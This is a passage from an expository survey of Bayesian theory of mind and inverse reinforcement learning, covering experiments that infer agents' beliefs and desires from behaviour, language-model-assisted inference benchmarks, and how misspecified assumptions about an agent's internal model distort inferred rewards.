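Bayesian theory of mind is a formal version of this ability. It models the agent as solving a POMDP, and so as acting on a belief instead of a full view of the state. The observer then works backwards from the agent's actions to its beliefs and desires. For a single action, Baker and colleagues write the calculation in a form equivalent to

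P(b₀, b₁, r, o, s | a) ∝ π(a | b₁, r) × P(b₁ | b₀, o) × p(o | s) × P(b₀, r, s).

The last term is the observer's prior over the agent's initial belief b₀, its reward function r and the state of the world s. The third term is the probability that the agent sees o when the world is in state s, which depends on where the agent is standing and what blocks its view. The second term describes how the agent revises b₀ into b₁ after seeing o. The first term is the softmax probability of the action, given the revised belief and the reward. In the yard, b₀ is the stale map, o is the sight of the pallets and b₁ is the corrected map.

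For a sequence of actions, the observer repeats the calculation at every step, carrying the beliefs forward. The result is a joint posterior, a probability for every combination of belief and desire. To find the probability of a desire alone, the observer adds up its probabilities over all the beliefs, as with the two rows for m = 5.

The observer's prior over goals can matter as much as the agent's behaviour. In an example from the 2011 paper by Baker and colleagues, Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. If he arrives after hours holding a book that is due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box. An observer whose list of possible goals leaves out returning a book will instead conclude that he thought the library was open.

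The method also allows for only some kinds of error. The agent may start with a false belief or fail to see something that would correct it, but the method assumes that it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The method doesn't cover a robot that sees the pallets but ignores them because it wants the way to be clear, or a robot with a mistaken internal model of what its own actions do.

### The food-truck experiments

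Baker and colleagues tested the method on a scenario in which a student leaves an office to get lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. The campus has only two parking spots for trucks, and one may be empty. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns back and eats at the Korean one.

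People who watch this conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although none appears on the screen. Walking past the Korean truck suggests that the student was hoping for something better, and turning away from the Lebanese truck leaves Mexican food as the only candidate. As with the robot at the pallets, the agent's reaction to a surprise lets the observer separate the belief from the desire.

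The researchers varied the shape of the building, the starting point, the path and the number of trucks to make 78 short animations. Shading marked the areas the student could not see. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly the student had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

In the 2011 analysis, the model's predictions correlated at 0.90 with people's average ratings of the student's desires and at 0.76 with their ratings of the student's beliefs, where 1 is a perfect match. Baker and colleagues compared it with a model in which the student never revises an initial belief. That model's correlations were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs. It could account for a student walking to a truck and then turning away only if the student had very strange initial beliefs.

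The 2017 paper appears to report the same ratings, since the participants and animations match, so it does not independently confirm the earlier paper. But it adds new rival models and a second experiment. TrueBelief assumes that the student knows where every truck is, the same mistake made by the observer who trusted the robot's map. NoCost puts no penalty on how far the student walks. MotionHeuristic has no model of a mind and predicts ratings directly from whether the student moves towards or away from each spot. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgments on scenarios not used to fit the model.

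| Model | Desires, first experiment | Beliefs, first experiment | Cart locations, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief predicts ratings of desires fairly well, because people usually walk towards what they want. It cannot predict ratings of beliefs, because it assumes the student is never wrong. NoCost also fails on beliefs, because if walking takes no effort, a long walk round a building is little evidence of how strongly the student expected to find something there.

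MotionHeuristic predicts people's belief ratings in the first experiment almost as well as the full model does. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions fall into two clusters with little variation within each, and that they had to fit ten separate weights to reach this accuracy. Even so, these belief ratings are weak evidence that people reason by inverse planning. The heuristic's poor results on desires and in the second experiment are stronger evidence.

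The score of 0.91 for desires is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes largely from predicting how people's ratings differ between seven broad types of animation, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. Within a type, the model's finer predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). Its finer predictions about beliefs were weakly related to the ratings (0.28).

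In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online had to infer the locations of three food carts from an agent's behaviour. The participants could not see the carts, but the agent could see each one once it came into view. Participants knew that the agent preferred the Afghan cart to the Burmese one and the Burmese to the Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. They saw still pictures of the agent's path. In one, the agent looks north, goes to look west, then returns north to eat. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and that the Afghan cart was in the west but closed. The model's inference matched theirs, and only one of its settings, for how reliably the agent acts, had been tuned to this kind of question in advance.

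People's judgments of beliefs varied more than their judgments of desires, and the model predicted the belief judgments less well. Baker and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a person reaching for a drink. Reaching for the glass shows what the person wants, but no movement shows as directly what they think is in it.

All these correlations measure agreement with human observers. The student is a shape on a screen with no real taste in food, so nobody can check whether the inferred desires are right. Agreement is the proper test for a theory of how people read one another, but it is only indirect evidence that a machine could find out what someone wants. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to be rational even where they are not. If so, a model that matched people's judgments would share this error. The five animations whose paths made no sense under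 any belief or desire also suggest that assuming rationality is a weakness. They produced most of the model's largest misses in 2011, and the 2017 analysis left them out.

### Temptation and the closed noodle shop

Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit may have no false beliefs about smoking. An observer who allows for false beliefs but no other kind of error will have to explain the smoking by attributing to the smoker a belief or desire they don't have. Evans and colleagues therefore added time inconsistency, the tendency to make plans and later abandon them, to their model.

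Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and a step of one day, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which is discounted to 110 / 2 = $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days, by about $3.40 to $3.20. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. The ordinary discount factor γ cannot produce this reversal, because adding the same delay to both rewards shrinks them in the same proportion.

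Suppose a donut is worth 10 to Alice and the food at a vegetarian café is worth 16. She passes a donut shop 3 steps into the 5-step walk to the café. When she sets out, the café counts as 16 / 6 = 2.7 and the donut as 10 / 4 = 2.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts as 10 and the café as 16 / 3 = 5.3, so she goes in.

Alice is what economists call a naive agent, because she does not foresee that she will change her mind. Beth, a sophisticated agent, does foresee this about herself and takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. An observer who rules out time inconsistency will infer from Alice eating donuts that she likes them best. If the observer allows for it, they can infer that she prefers the café, though not overwhelmingly, because she would not have set out for it unless it was worth more than 15 to her and would not have given in if it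 had been worth more than 30.

Evans and colleagues treated the agent's utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise level and type (naive, sophisticated or consistent) as unknowns. They assumed at the start that every setting within a fixed range was equally likely. They then wrote a short program that plans as an agent with given settings would, ran it over a grid of settings, and scored each combination by how likely an agent with those settings would be to take the observed walk.

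In one test, the model was given three walks by the same agent, who ate at a donut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. It assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café. On the second walk, the agent had taken a detour that is best explained as avoiding temptation, which suggested that the two donut shop visits were lapses. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and attributed the café visit to noise.

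The 59% figure would be higher if the observer had initially thought random behaviour less likely, because randomness is the main rival explanation for the detour.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% said that the agent preferred the café. They take this as agreement with the model, but it is weak evidence because a split of 27 to 23 could easily come from guessing. The 54% also measures something different from the model's 59%, since 50 people who were each 59% sure of the café would all have chosen it. The result does show that people don't simply pick the place the agent visited most, or nearly all of them would have said donuts.

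An agent may not know which places are open, so it can act on a false belief. In the closed noodle shop example, the agent takes the same roundabout walk that would suit someone avoiding donuts, but it may have wanted noodles instead. In the model's posterior, the belief and the desire depend on each other. The walk fits best with a strong liking for noodles if the agent was confident that the shop was open, but it gives no evidence about whether the agent likes noodles if the agent knew the shop was closed.

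Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the walks in their own words, without telling them what the agent knew or liked. Thirty-one people explained the direct walk, and 40 explained the roundabout one. The direct walk passes up a nearer donut shop and ends at a further one. One person wrote that the agent "did not know there was a closer location", and others suggested that the agent liked the further shop better or had given in to temptation. For the roundabout walk, people mentioned the noodle shop that the agent had not known was closed.

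The researchers sorted the answers into four categories. The model's three most plausible explanations for each walk were the same as the participants'. Both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above time inconsistency. The model ranked time inconsistency lower because temptation explains the walk only for a narrow range of values, such as 15 to 30 for Alice's café, whereas a belief that the noodle shop is open explains it for many values.

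People's ranking of the explanations depended on what they knew about the agent. In a separate experiment, 120 people learnt that the agent had accurate knowledge and had gone straight to the vegetarian café twice before. They gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. An observer can therefore draw different conclusions from the same walk, depending on whether they have reason to think the agent knows the facts.

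### Letting a language model supply the possibilities

In all these experiments, a researcher listed in advance every desire and belief the agent might have, and a planning program computed how each would lead to action. This is feasible for three food trucks, but in a real kitchen someone might be looking for any of a hundred objects in any of a dozen cupboards. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to propose possible desires and beliefs, to judge how likely each makes the observed behaviour, or both.

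*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for inferring people's goals and beliefs, with 600 two-choice questions about 134 simulated videos of people searching for things at home. In one false-belief question, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that holds crisps, a remote control and a bottle of wine. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one inside? She probably does, since she is about to open the cabinet, but she is wrong.

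BIP-ALM turns the video and text into a list of states and actions and compares the two answers by inverse planning. It uses a language model, trained on examples of household behaviour, to estimate how likely someone who wants a cupcake is to open the cabinet if they think there is one inside, and how likely if they think there isn't. It then combines the ratio of these probabilities with the evidence from earlier steps to choose an answer. The language model replaces the softmax formula and the planning behind it.

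Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, made the approach work with much larger language models. Training the largest one, with 405 billion parameters, on household behaviour would have been expensive. They trained a small model instead and compared it with an untrained copy of itself:

adjusted probability ∝ large model's probability × trained small model's ÷ untrained small model's.

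If training triples the small model's probability that someone who wants wine will open the fridge, the method also triples the large model's probability, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly when it had both video and text.

| Observer | True beliefs | False beliefs | Goal, given a false belief | Goal, after a failed search | All questions |
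|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 97 | 92 | 83 | 93 |
| GPT-4V alone | 94 | 13 | 27 | 4 | 44 |
| BIP-ALM with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 88 | 68 | 77 | 72 | 77 |
| Planner with Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 92 | 76 | 80 | 76 | 81 |

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 13% on the false-belief questions, where guessing would score 50%, so its error was systematic. It did well when the object was in the cabinet and badly when it wasn't, as we would expect from an observer who assumes that people know what is inside. Inverse planning removed most of this error, but even the best planner got about a quarter of these questions wrong, while people missed about one in thirty.

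BIP-ALM needs someone to specify which beliefs and goals matter. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model for this too. It starts with the fewest unknowns that seem necessary, has the language model suggest a few values for each, and computes a posterior. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another unknown or looks further back in time.

In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. The system first models only the state of the roses, what Kavya could see and what she believes, and gives a 50% probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. It then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and her action of starting to arrange the roses. Someone with that goal would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so Kavya's action suggests that she thinks they are fresh.

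With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM averaged 80.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. On MMToM-QA, the score rose from 44% to 75.5%. A version for which the researchers chose the unknowns by hand did only slightly better, averaging 82.7%.

But AutoToM chooses which unknowns to consider by scoring each set on how certain an answer it gives, minus a small penalty for each unknown. This rule would favour the wrong analysis of the delivery robot. The observer who trusts the map is 73% sure that m = 5, while the one who allows for a stale map is only 63% sure. Trusting the map also requires fewer unknowns, so a system that followed the rule would have no reason to add the map's accuracy as an unknown. The rule works in Kavya's case because considering more unknowns happens to make the answer more certain.

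Zhang, Jin and colleagues note that the language model also sometimes proposes irrelevant explanations, misjudges probabilities when several explanations are similar, or misses an unknown that matters. For example, if the possibility that the map is stale is never proposed, the observer can't give it any probability.

### Learning about beliefs without an answer key

Recordings of real behaviour are not labelled with what the person believed. *MindZero* (2026) describes a way to train a model without such labels. The model proposes beliefs and goals, and a planner or another language model estimates how likely the observed actions would be under each proposal. Training rewards proposals that make the actions more likely and that were more plausible beforehand, although the researchers sometimes treat all proposals as equally plausible.

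In that case, the method can have the same problem as the robot's observer. The 4-step detour is most likely, at 95%, if m = 5 and the map is stale. The true explanation gives it a probability of only 73%. A belief that explains behaviour well gains support, but the explanation that best fits a single day's behaviour is often false, so the method needs good priors or varied behaviour to learn from.

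In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) infer beliefs from what people did in disaster evacuations. Someone in the path of a wildfire may hold several connected beliefs, such as "my home is in danger" and "I might be injured", that can strengthen each other. The model learns these connections and how the beliefs change as news arrives. But without labels for the beliefs, it could swap the meanings of "believes" and "doesn't believe" throughout and fit the behaviour equally well. Chen and colleagues prevent this by tying each belief to a language model's reading of the sentence that describes it.

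Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, worked around the lack of labels for beliefs by simulating walkers whose beliefs they knew. Each walker chooses among 24 open places but falsely believes that some are closed. The system compares a walker's long-term habits with its recent trips. If a walker often visited a bakery but has stopped, this suggests it believes the bakery has closed. A walker who no longer liked bread would also stop, but the simulation rules this out by keeping tastes fixed. The researchers say they do not claim that behaviour alone could identify the beliefs.

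Robots have begun to use the same kind of inference with people. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together, each seeing it from a different side, and the robot does not know which design the person has in mind. A language model predicts what the person would do for each possible design, given the view from the person's side. Another call to the model compares these predictions with what the person did. The robot uses the resulting probabilities to plan its own moves and decide what to say.

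### Where language models still misread false beliefs

Language models have improved greatly on false-belief questions since GPT-4V. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, on MMToM-QA. It answered 98% of the belief questions correctly without any inverse planning. That is six mistakes in 300 questions, so it got at least 94 of the 100 false-belief questions right.

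On questions about goals, GPT-5.4 alone scored 49.7%, no better than guessing. Adding structured inverse planning raised the score to 91.3%, slightly above the human score of 88.5%. A model can therefore be very good at inferring someone's beliefs when given their goal, but poor at inferring their goal from a search that may be based on a false belief.

Unaided models have done worst on failed searches, in which someone opens a cupboard, looks inside and closes it without taking anything. The person presumably wanted something that wasn't there, just as the student who turned away from the Lebanese truck wanted the absent Mexican one. On questions about such searches, a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, chose correctly only 1.3% of the time, almost always picking an object the person had just seen and left behind. With Liao and colleagues' method, it scored 85.3%.

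One method keeps a separate record for each character, containing only what that character saw, heard or did. It also checks what each piece of evidence can support. Suppose Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing. If Jessica thought the magazine was there, she was trying to help but was mistaken. If she knew it was on the table, she was probably misleading him. Her words fit either goal, so the observer has to work out what she believed before judging what she wanted.

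To test the records, Liao and colleagues took 50 stories and varied where an object ended up and which characters saw it move. When a character had not seen the move, the system gave that character's belief correctly 22% of the time without separate records and 99% of the time with them. Both versions always gave the object's real location correctly, so the version without records presumably made the stale-map mistake of assuming that the characters knew it too.

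The 99% is a best case, because the stories specify who witnessed each event. An observer watching a real kitchen would have to work out whether someone had noticed a box being moved behind them. All the models Liao and colleagues tested also had more trouble inferring goals when the object was still far away and the observer had to consider where the person might go next.

Passing a false-belief test does not show how a model got the answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could pass a standard test and fail a trivial variation of it. In the standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but the model often still said that the person believed it was chocolate. This is the opposite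 of GPT-4V's error, and equally harmful to an observer, who would treat a choice that the person made knowingly as the result of a mistake.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, to see how it solves such tasks. They found a group of components in the middle layers that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a separate group in later layers that retrieves the answer. The first group does not seem specific to minds, since it also plays a part in tasks about things like photographs that no longer match the scene. For the delivery robot, detecting such a mismatch might be enough to notice that the map is out of date. To work out what the robot wants, the observer would also have to ask which goals would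 make the detour sensible on the old map.

MMToM-QA tests only part of that step. Its main false-belief questions state the person's goal and ask about the belief, or state the false belief and ask about the goal. The observer in the yard has to infer both m and what the map shows from the same detour.

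## What happens when the agent is wrong about how its actions work?

A delivery robot can have a perfect map of the yard and still be wrong about how its wheels handle mud. Suppose it only slightly dislikes mud (m = 1), but believes that it gets stuck on one crossing in five and that freeing itself takes 10 units of effort. It therefore expects each crossing to add 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units. In fact, it has new tyres and never gets stuck. The robot takes a 2-step detour to avoid the mud but refuses a 4-step one, just as a robot with m = 3 would if it knew it never got stuck. An observer who knows about the tyres, and assumes the robot does too, concludes that m lies between 2 and 4.

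The robot's mistake about its tyres can last longer than a mistake about its map. It knew its map was out of date as soon as it saw the pallets. But it already expects four out of five crossings to go well, so one trouble-free crossing gives it very little evidence about its tyres.

People make this kind of mistake too, like the doctor who overrated a drug. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the examples of hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road. A pilot who underestimates gravity fires the engine too late and hits the ground. An observer who overlooks the mistake concludes that the pilot doesn't mind crashing.

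The size of the false preference follows from the definition of the Q-value. Write p for the true transition model, p̂ for the agent's internal model and V for the value that the agent itself expects. The agent works out its Q-values with p̂. An observer who uses p instead gets exactly the same Q-values, and so the same behaviour, from the reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ [p̂(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)] V(s′).

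The added term is the future value that the agent wrongly expects from the action. For the robot, ignoring discounting, crossing the mud has a true reward of −1 and the imagined risk of getting stuck adds −2, so r′ is −3. Many other reward functions also fit, but because r′ fits perfectly, the observer can't tell from the data that anything is wrong. They might be able to tell if they allowed the reward to depend on only a few features, because then perhaps no reward function would fit well.

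### How wrong can the observer afford to be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which false assumptions an observer can get away with. They suppose that the observer has unlimited data and settles on a reward function R′ that satisfies

f(R′) = g(R*).

Here R* is the demonstrator's true reward function, g is how the demonstrator really turns rewards into behaviour, and f is how the observer assumes the demonstrator does this. The observer's assumption is safe if every R′ that satisfies the equation has the same optimal policies as R*.

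An observer who assumes softmax choice can be wrong about the noise in many ways and still infer a reward with the right optimal policies, as long as the demonstrator, in every state, takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. False beliefs about dynamics break this condition. For example, a pilot who underestimates gravity fires the engine too late on most descents, so the observer mistakes late firing for the best action.

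Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard models of choice is safe when the observer is wrong about the discount factor or the transition model the demonstrator plans with. But they counted even a slight difference in optimal policies as a failure, and they thought a nearly correct transition model would probably lead to a similar reward function.

A small error in the observer's model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the inferred reward function as a distance from the true one. The distance ignores overall scale and any differences that never affect behaviour. It is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. With any error in the transition model or the discount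 factor, however small, the observer has no guarantee of getting within 0.5 of the truth. If we picture the two standardised reward functions as arrows, a distance of 0.5 means that they point 60° apart.

The proofs use pairs of reward functions that lead to the same behaviour under one set of assumptions and different behaviour under another. Suppose a robot's wheels grip on 80% of crossings and slip on 20%, and its reward function includes a bonus of 100 for every grip and a penalty of 400 for every slip. These average 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0 per crossing, so a robot that plans with these probabilities behaves as if neither existed. An observer who assumes 80% therefore can't tell whether the robot has them. If the right figure is 79%, they average 79 − 84 = −5 per crossing, enough to justify a 5-step detour. Making both ten times larger would justify a 50-step detour.

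A similar pair works for the discount factor. Suppose a robot gets 900 for entering a charging bay, loses 100 for each further step it stays there and loses 1,000 when it leaves. At γ = 0.9, entering and leaving immediately is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. Staying for any length of time is also worth 0. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 could therefore attribute these rewards to a robot that ignores the bay. But at γ = 0.89, entering and leaving immediately is worth 10, so a robot with these rewards would go out of its way to visit the bay.

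No engineer would propose such a reward function, and this is the main limit on the theorems. They rule out a guarantee when the observer considers every possible reward function, but they don't show that the typical error is large. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward functions could remove the troublesome pairs, though the observer would have to be sure that the restriction hadn't excluded the true reward function.

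A third theorem shows that small errors in the observed policy, such as those from a limited number of demonstrations, can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Under softmax choice, for example, a robot that very slightly likes mud and one that very slightly dislikes it both choose almost at random, so a small error in the observed choice frequencies can reverse the sign of the inferred reward for mud.

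By contrast, a wrong value of α does no harm in this setting, provided the observer also lets the cost of a step vary. An observer who assumes half the true α then infers rewards that are all twice their true size, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the observer fixed the cost of a step at 1, the whole error would end up in m.

These errors matter less to someone who, like Abbeel and Ng, only wants to perform as well as an expert. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer paper that collects and extends these results, focuses mainly on finding out what a person really wants.

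### Estimating everything at once

One response is to treat the internal model as another unknown. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, look for the reward weights w, the internal model p̂ and the true transition model p that together make the whole record most probable. They maximise

Σ [ln π(a | s; w, p̂) + ln p(s′ | s, a)],

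where the sum runs over the recorded steps. The first term scores the demonstrator's choices, which depend on what they want and what they expect. The second scores what happened next.

A demonstrator's choices can carry information about places they never went. If a demonstrator keeps taking the long way round a forest, either the forest is unpleasant or moving through it is unreliable. Ordinary methods that estimate the transition model only from recorded moves cannot estimate how movement works in the forest, because no moves were recorded there.

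Herman and colleagues tested this on a simulated traveller crossing a satellite image. A move succeeded 80% of the time in open country but only 30% in forest. The joint method needed fewer demonstrations than two earlier methods to predict the traveller's behaviour well, and it estimated the transition model more accurately. It also made better predictions when they applied the estimated rewards and transition model to a second image.

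But Herman and colleagues assumed in this experiment that the traveller knew the true dynamics, so p̂ and p were the same, and every recorded move was also evidence of what the traveller expected. Without that assumption, the recorded moves are evidence only of p. An observer then has to infer both the reward and the traveller's internal model from the choices alone, which is impossible without further assumptions.

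### Starting from tasks with a known goal

Reddy and colleagues supply the missing information by first having the observer watch people do tasks whose rewards it already knows. Because the observer knows the goal, odd behaviour must come from the person's internal model of how their actions work. The observer can then use that model to infer rewards in new tasks.

Suppose the observer knows that m = 1 for ordinary parcels but doesn't know q, the probability the delivery robot assigns to getting stuck. The robot takes a 2-step detour and refuses a 4-step one, so 1 + 10q must lie between 2 and 4, which puts q between 0.1 and 0.3. Next, the robot carries eggs, and the observer doesn't know the new m. The robot takes a 6-step detour and refuses an 8-step one, so m + 10q lies between 6 and 8, and m is between 3 and 7. If the robot's true values are m = 5 and q = 0.2, this range contains the true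 m. An observer who assumes that the robot knows about its tyres sets q to 0 and gets a range of 6 to 8 for m, which is too high.

In general, the method looks for the single internal model p̂ that makes the actions in all the training tasks most probable. It maximises

Σ ln πᵢ(a | s), subject to Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)],

where i numbers the tasks and Rᵢ is the known reward for task i. As in maximum causal entropy, πᵢ and Vᵢ both follow from Qᵢ. In practice the program allows small violations of the constraint and penalises their squares, which avoids solving a new planning problem for each candidate model.

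One training task isn't enough to identify the person's internal model, because a model in which every button leads straight to the one target would explain any sequence of presses. With several targets, the same model has to explain the presses toward all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried a prior that assumes the person is wrong only about which button does what, not about which moves are possible.

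The method assumes that the observer knows the training rewards, and either knows the real dynamics or learns them separately. It also assumes that the person plans nearly optimally with whatever internal model they have, and that this model stays the same throughout. This last assumption suits someone who has practised with a system and still finds it awkward, but not a beginner who is learning fast.

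Reddy and colleagues first tested it on simulated people in a 7 by 7 grid, where any cell could be the target. One simulated person confused the buttons in the same way everywhere, for example mixing up "left" and "down". Another confused them differently from place to place. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the method learnt accurate internal models, especially for the person with the consistent mix-up, and accuracy improved with more tasks. The prior about buttons helped with the consistent mix-up but had uneven effects when the mix-up varied by place.

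In a second simulation, a person steered a moving point while believing that inertia didn't exist. Pressing a key changed the point's acceleration, but the person thought it changed the velocity directly, so they kept overshooting the target. The method recovered this false belief, including the value of zero for inertia.

They then returned to the grid to infer unknown rewards from the behaviour of the person with the consistent mix-up. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed under the assumption that the person knew what the buttons did, but recovered accurate rewards with the learned internal model. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated the rewards and internal model together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The comparison somewhat favours the two-stage method, because only that method was given data from tasks with known rewards, but it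 was designed to use such data.

### Twelve people and a lunar lander

The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Twelve people played 45 rounds with help from the program and 45 without. The flags could be in any of nine places, each of which was a separate training task.

Without help, people crashed often and played as if gravity were weaker than it was. The program compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to find an internal model that would explain their play. The best explanation was that people expected a slower game with weaker forces.

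The program used this model to help. When the player pressed a key, it worked out where the player would expect the craft to go in the slower game. It then chose the real action most likely to take the craft there:

action = the a that minimises D( p̂(s′ | s, player's key) ‖ p(s′ | s, a) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The program never needed to know where the player wanted to land.

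People landed successfully more often and crashed less often with this help (p < 0.0001 for both). The craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players made 84 actions a minute, compared with 18 without help. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the craft had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Even without help, they rated their understanding of how to complete the task at 6.42, so confusion about the goal can't explain the crashes.

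These results show that the learned model was useful, but they are weaker evidence that the players believed what the model implies. The help may have worked because a slower craft is easier to land, and the study compared it only with no help, not with another way of slowing the craft. The players may also have understood the physics but reacted too slowly to use it. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to work with.

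The study also didn't test whether the method can find out what people want, because every player had the same goal and the experimenters knew it. The evidence that learning a person's internal model improves estimates of their rewards comes entirely from the simulated person on the grid.

### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists estimate internal models for a different reason. They want to work out what an animal is thinking from how it behaves. An animal that keeps returning to an empty feeding place may be hungry or careless, or may believe that food reappears there faster than it does. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) treats the animal as acting optimally under assumptions about the world that may be false, and tries to recover those assumptions.

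IRL assumes the dynamics are known, while inverse optimal control assumes the rewards are known. Inverse rational control estimates both the rewards and the agent's internal model by finding the values that make the observed behaviour most probable. Because it uses a POMDP, it can also trace how the agent's beliefs change from moment to moment. The 2018 version demonstrates the method on a foraging task in which an animal has to combine what it sees now with its memory of past rewards.

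Later versions deal with continuous movement, such as steering. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) trains a single neural network on the whole range of possible internal models and rewards, which avoids solving a new planning problem for each combination. The network takes a combination as input and produces the best behaviour for an animal with that internal model and those rewards. The observer then searches for the combination whose behaviour looks most like the real animal's.

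The 2020 paper of the same title calls such behaviour "rational but not optimal" and reports that the method recovers the true model of rational agents. This test needs agents whose true model is already known, so it checks the calculation, not whether real animals plan this way. The researcher must also choose in advance which features of the world an animal can be wrong about. If an animal returns to an empty feeding place out of habit, the method will still represent the habit as a belief about food.

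### How much to trust the demonstrator's model

Instead of learning the internal model from separate tasks, an observer can start with an opinion about how accurate it is. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this opinion as a single number, λ. They choose the reward and the internal model together to maximise the average over the record of

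ln π(a | s) + λ ln p̂(s′ | s, a).

The second term penalises an internal model that assigns low probability to the recorded events. Suppose the record contains ten crossings of the mud, and the robot never got stuck. The term multiplies the prior probability of a robot that expects to get stuck one time in five by 0.8 to the power 10λ, relative to a robot that expects never to get stuck. With λ = 0.1 the factor is 0.8, so the observer still treats the false belief as plausible. With λ = 1 it is 0.11, and with λ = 10 it is about two in ten billion.

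Wei and colleagues liken a very small λ to the method of Herman and colleagues. The comparison fits the general form of that method, which leaves the internal model free. The version that Herman and colleagues tested, in which the internal model is the same as the true one, corresponds to λ = 1.

Wei and colleagues tried three values of λ on a simulated traveller crossing a 5-by-5 grid to reach one corner. They expressed the rewards as the probability that each cell was the target, so a perfect answer would give the corner 100%. At λ = 0.001 the method gave it 21%. At 0.5 and 10 it gave 43% and 41%, and most of the rest went to nearby cells. An ordinary method that first estimated the dynamics and then the reward gave 36%. With the smallest λ, the inferred internal model also included diagonal moves towards the goal, which the grid didn't allow. The method attributed part of the traveller's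 behaviour to this optimism, and so attributed less of it to reward.

The main finding is that a cautious policy emerges when λ is large, even though nobody asked for one. The method explains the expert's behaviour by raising the value of what the expert did and lowering the value of what the learner might do instead. It can lower that value by changing the reward or the internal model. The prior keeps the model accurate where there are records, but elsewhere the model can become pessimistic. If nobody in the record ever drove over ice, the learner plans as if driving over ice would go badly.

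They tested this on three simulated bodies that learn to run or hop, with three sets of records for each. Their methods outperformed the alternatives in six of the nine cases and were close to the best in two more. In the ninth, the records covered little of the expert's behaviour and the pessimism may have been too strong.

This success has little to do with false beliefs, because the scores measure how well the learner moves, not whether it has understood an expert. A large λ would make the observer misread the pilot, since it would force the inferred internal model to agree with real gravity, and the observer would then have to explain the crashes by the pilot's preferences. A small λ lets the observer attribute to the pilot whatever belief makes the behaviour look sensible. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

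### Planning with a simplified picture

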